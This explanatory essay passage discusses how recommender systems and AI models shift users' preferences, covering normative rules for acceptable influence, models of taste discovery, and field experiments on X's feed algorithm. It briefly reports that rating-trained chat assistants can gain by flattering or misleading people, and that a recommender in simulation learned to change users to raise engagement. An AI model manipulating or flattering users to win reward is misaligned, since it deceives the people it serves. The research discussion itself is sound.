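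The last rule in the table, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows influence only if every version of the person expects to do at least as well as if the system did nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better for one version without making another worse off. A language course might pass, since the beginner and the fluent speaker could both be glad of it. Bob's feed can't pass if it includes any conspiracy content, because the original Bob objects to it.

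Another example shows why a better formula may not exist. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores nudges at −100 and being left alone at 10. Energized Diana scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores were the same, but many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone. Any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases the same way. Carroll and colleagues accept that this description leaves out things that matter, such as whether the influence works by deceiving the person, but they doubt that anyone could elicit all such information and express it as rewards.

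Some systems already apply some of these rules without stating them. Recommenders that learn from clicks over time come close to judging by the person's preferences at each moment. Chat assistants that learn from people's ratings come closer to judging by the person's preferences at the end, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to flatter or mislead them.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply in *Constructive Alignment* that influence is neither avoidable nor bad in itself, and that a rule that usually recommends inaction is of little use. They propose that a system maximize its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change the person. One limit concerns conflict between layers of preference, which range from momentary wants through goals and identity to values. For example, someone may work more to support their family until the long hours harm it.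 Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not end up with too much regret about the course taken.

Bob the believer would have no regrets, so endorsement alone has the same weakness as the rule that uses the person's final preferences. The proposal therefore also depends on its limits on manipulation and distorting beliefs, and someone has to set a tolerance for each. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* calls it a failure of alignment when a system earns reward for acting against users' true preferences, but in Bob's and Diana's cases the dispute is over which preferences are the true ones.

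### Discovering a taste

The viewer in the film example may never have watched a thriller at first. In that case, the 4 was only a guess, and the 9 is what she liked all along. A recommender that avoided every shift from her initial taste would have kept her from finding out that she liked thrillers.

*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models people whose tastes are fixed but unknown to them. A consumer tries bundles of goods, or products with several features, and estimates how much she likes each part from how much she enjoyed the whole. She revises her estimates only when she enjoys the whole more or less than she expected.

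Suppose she believes that a thriller is worth 3 to her and a certain actor is also worth 3, when the true values are 1 and 5. If the service shows her only thrillers with that actor, each film is worth 6 on average, just as she expected, so she never discovers her mistake, however many she watches. A thriller without the actor would be worth 1 on average instead of 3, and she would start to correct her estimates.

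A user learns most when she sees items one at a time. A provider that knows her mistakes can choose bundles that preserve them or make them worse. Even without that knowledge, a provider can slow her learning by recommending items that already appear often in her history, or speed it up by separating items she usually sees together. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that recommendation algorithms could add such variation without major redesign.

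Their model clearly distinguishes learning from manipulation because the viewer has a true taste to compare her estimate with. Exposure that moves her estimate towards that taste helps her learn, while exposure designed to keep the estimate wrong manipulates her. This test fails if thrillers change the taste itself, as conspiracy theories change Bob's.

Ratings alone can't show whether a recommender changed a viewer's tastes or helped the viewer discover them. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 film viewers simulated by language models received recommendations only for action and horror films. Their ratings of those genres rose, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The paper attributes this to the known effect of repeated exposure, but real viewers who were discovering that they liked horror would give the same ratings.

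A system can infer more about a person's preferences if it accounts for how that person learns. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of two buttons that each produce an apple or a banana at random. An experienced user knows the buttons make no difference, so her choices don't reveal which fruit she likes. A beginner's choices can reveal her taste, even though it stays the same, because she is still learning what the buttons do. If she gets an apple and presses the same button again, she probably likes apples, and if she switches, she probably prefers bananas.

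In a larger simulated task with 25 possible sets of preferences, an observer that wrongly assumed a learner's behaviour was fixed gave the true set a probability barely above the 4 percent it started with. An observer that allowed for learning did much better in most cases, even when it had some details of the learning process wrong. The learners were simple programs, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on people.

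In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) studied real users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They asked users what they expected of films they hadn't seen and randomly varied which of those films the site recommended. Recommendations raised viewing by more than awareness of a film alone would. They also changed users' expectations, reduced uncertainty most for the films users were least sure about, and led users to look for more information. At least part of a recommender's influence therefore comes from giving users information about films, and penalising every change in behaviour would suppress that part too.

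### What happens when a real feed changes

A feed that ranks political posts can change more than what its users see. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment on the social network X, which offered both an algorithmic and a chronological feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid active US users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. The table shows the effect of being assigned to switch feeds, in percentage points, compared with people who kept the feed they already used.

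| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching on had statistically significant effects, but switching off did not. Neither measurably changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

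The accounts people followed probably explain much of the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and fewer by news organizations. Users began to follow some of the conservative activists, and those who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed. Gauthier and colleagues think this may also be why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one.

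Some of the asymmetry may instead come from differences between the participants. Only 24 percent had used the chronological feed before the experiment, and people who choose it may react differently to an algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't change the results, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality.

The asymmetry also makes natural shifts harder to estimate. A company might give its current users a random or chronological feed to find out how their tastes would evolve without the recommender, but the recommender has already changed those users. The shifts the company measures may look natural even though they are partly the recommender's earlier effect.

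Reordering a feed can change how people feel about political opponents, even when the posts stay the same. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that reordered people's X feeds in real time for ten days. Some participants saw posts with hostility towards political opponents or democratic norms higher up, and others saw them lower down. According to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, the team removed nothing. People who saw more of these posts felt about 2 points cooler towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer. According to Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, the study had just over 1,200 participants, and shifts of this size previously took at least three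 years.

Gauthier and colleagues found no such change in feelings towards the other party, perhaps because X's own algorithm doesn't sort posts by hostility as directly as the researchers in the other experiment did. Both experiments show that ranking can change people, but not that a recommender learned to change them because this would increase later engagement. Carroll and colleagues have demonstrated that step only in simulation.

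Users who know a recommender influences them can also resist by consuming less of what it offers. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) prove in a mathematical model that this can limit the shift in users' opinions while still giving them some value from the recommender. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to social networks and notes that the platform benefits more from passive users, since it gains from consumption. Holding back also gives the recommender a misleading signal. If a viewer skips a thriller because she doesn't want to become a thriller fan, the service records only that she skipped it, just as it would if she found thrillers boring.
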